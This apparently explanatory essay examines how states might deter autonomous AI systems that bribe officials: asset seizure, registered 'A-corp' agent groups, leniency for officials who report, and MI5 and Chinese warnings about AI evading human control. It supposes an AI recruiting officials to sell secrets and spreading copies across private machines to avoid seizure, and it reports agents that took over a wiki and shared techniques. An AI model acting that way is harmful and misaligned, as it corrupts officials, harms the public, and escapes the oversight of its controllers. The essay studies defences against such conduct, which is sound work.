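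Authorities can take away an AI system's accounts, its money and the computers it runs on. Losing its money stops the system from paying anyone, even if it never considered the risk. Whether the threat of seizure also deters it depends on how much it could lose from one report. Suppose approaching an official costs $4, has a 0.1% chance of producing a recruit worth $100,000, and has a 0.5% chance of leading to a seizure. The expected gain is $100. If investigators can seize only $10,000, the expected cost is $54 and the approach is worth making. If they have linked the reports and can seize $50,000, the expected cost is $254 and the approach isn't worth making. These numbers are assumed, and the calculation matters only to a system that weighs costs this way.

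Seizure is easier when the computers belong to a cloud company that will obey a court order than when copies of the system run on private machines in several countries, which makes it much harder. Krook describes a proposal to register a person's AI agents as a group, called an "A-corp", that could sign contracts and hold money in its own name. Each action would be traceable to an identifiable human, and a court could fine the group or bankrupt it. This could work for agents whose owners want to do legitimate business. Whoever set up a system to bribe officials would have little reason to register it, unless banks and platforms refused to deal with unregistered agents.

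### Lenient treatment for officials who come forward

In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed making it legal to give "harassment bribes", which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund. When both sides are guilty, both have a reason to keep quiet. Under Basu's proposal only the official would be guilty, so the person who paid could report the official afterwards and recover the money. Officials who expect this should be less willing to demand a bribe.

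Jean Drèze, a development economist, objected that legal bribes might come to seem acceptable, and that few people would bother to complain. Klaus Abbink and colleagues tested immunity for the payer in a 2014 laboratory experiment. Immunity reduced demands for bribes, but less so when the official could retaliate.

With an AI recruiter, the leniency would have to go to the official who takes the bribe instead of the payer. A system without an operator has no criminal liability for the law to remove, while the official knows about the crime and fears prison. Basu's reasoning still applies, since an official who can safely report the payer is a danger to the payer. His moral argument is harder to apply, because someone who has to pay a bribe to get a tax refund is a victim, while an official who has sold secrets has harmed other people.

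The discount for confessing would have to be large. The official in the earlier bribery example faces a 10% chance of losing $700,000 by staying silent, an average loss of $70,000. Confessing makes the punishment certain, so the official is better off confessing only if the penalty falls below $70,000, a cut of more than 90%. If investigators have linked several reports and the chance of capture has risen to 50%, any cut of more than half would be enough. Better detection therefore lets the state offer a smaller discount.

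Generous terms may also lead officials to sell secrets first and confess only when they sense trouble. The state could reduce this risk by offering full immunity only to officials who confess before passing on any secrets. Those who confess later should still receive a lighter punishment, because an official who has nothing to gain by confessing may go on selling secrets.

A bolder version would let officials keep an unsolicited bribe if they report it at once and give nothing in return. Suppose a recruiter pays $5,000 in advance to each person who agrees, and half of them report it and keep the money. Each real recruit then costs $10,000, even if the police never find the recruiter. This could hurt an AI system that the threat of prison doesn't deter. But some officials might go looking for bribes, or invent them to explain money from elsewhere, so investigators would have to check every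 claim.

### What security services say about autonomous AI

In his October 2025 speech, McCallum said MI5 needed to "scope out" possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The Independent (2025) described this as work on "rogue" AI, a word McCallum did not use. Earlier in the speech he described how Russia recruits people online, but he did not connect the two subjects or say that any AI system had recruited anyone.

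A year later he spent more time on the subject. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he described the risks posed by AI itself as "the alignment problem", and said humans had no experience of an opponent able to out-think them. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5 to work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. But the misuse of AI that worried him most was making biological weapons.

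The recruitment he described was still done by people. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5's caseload of threats from foreign states had quadrupled in a decade, and that he described Russia as "scrambling" to pay criminals and exploit naive volunteers. The 2023 Act had led to dozens of arrests in three years, according to Gândul's *Șeful MI5 avertizează că teroriștii ar putea obține arme biologice*. Arrests are weak evidence of how well the law works, because some of these cases may not end in conviction.

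China's Ministry of State Security based its September 2026 warning on the agents that took over the German wiki. The ministry argued that agents become harder to contain when they share techniques, and advised organisations to limit what agents can access, stop unauthorised actions immediately and keep the records. The warning also served Beijing's interests, since the agents belonged to an American company. It was about agents cooperating and did not mention attempts to recruit officials.

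Public statements like these are a limited guide to what the services know, because the services have reasons to hide their best evidence and to publicize threats that justify their budgets. Still, MI5 has identified Russian and Iranian recruitment through online proxies as a present problem, and in 2025 it described autonomous AI as a potential future one.
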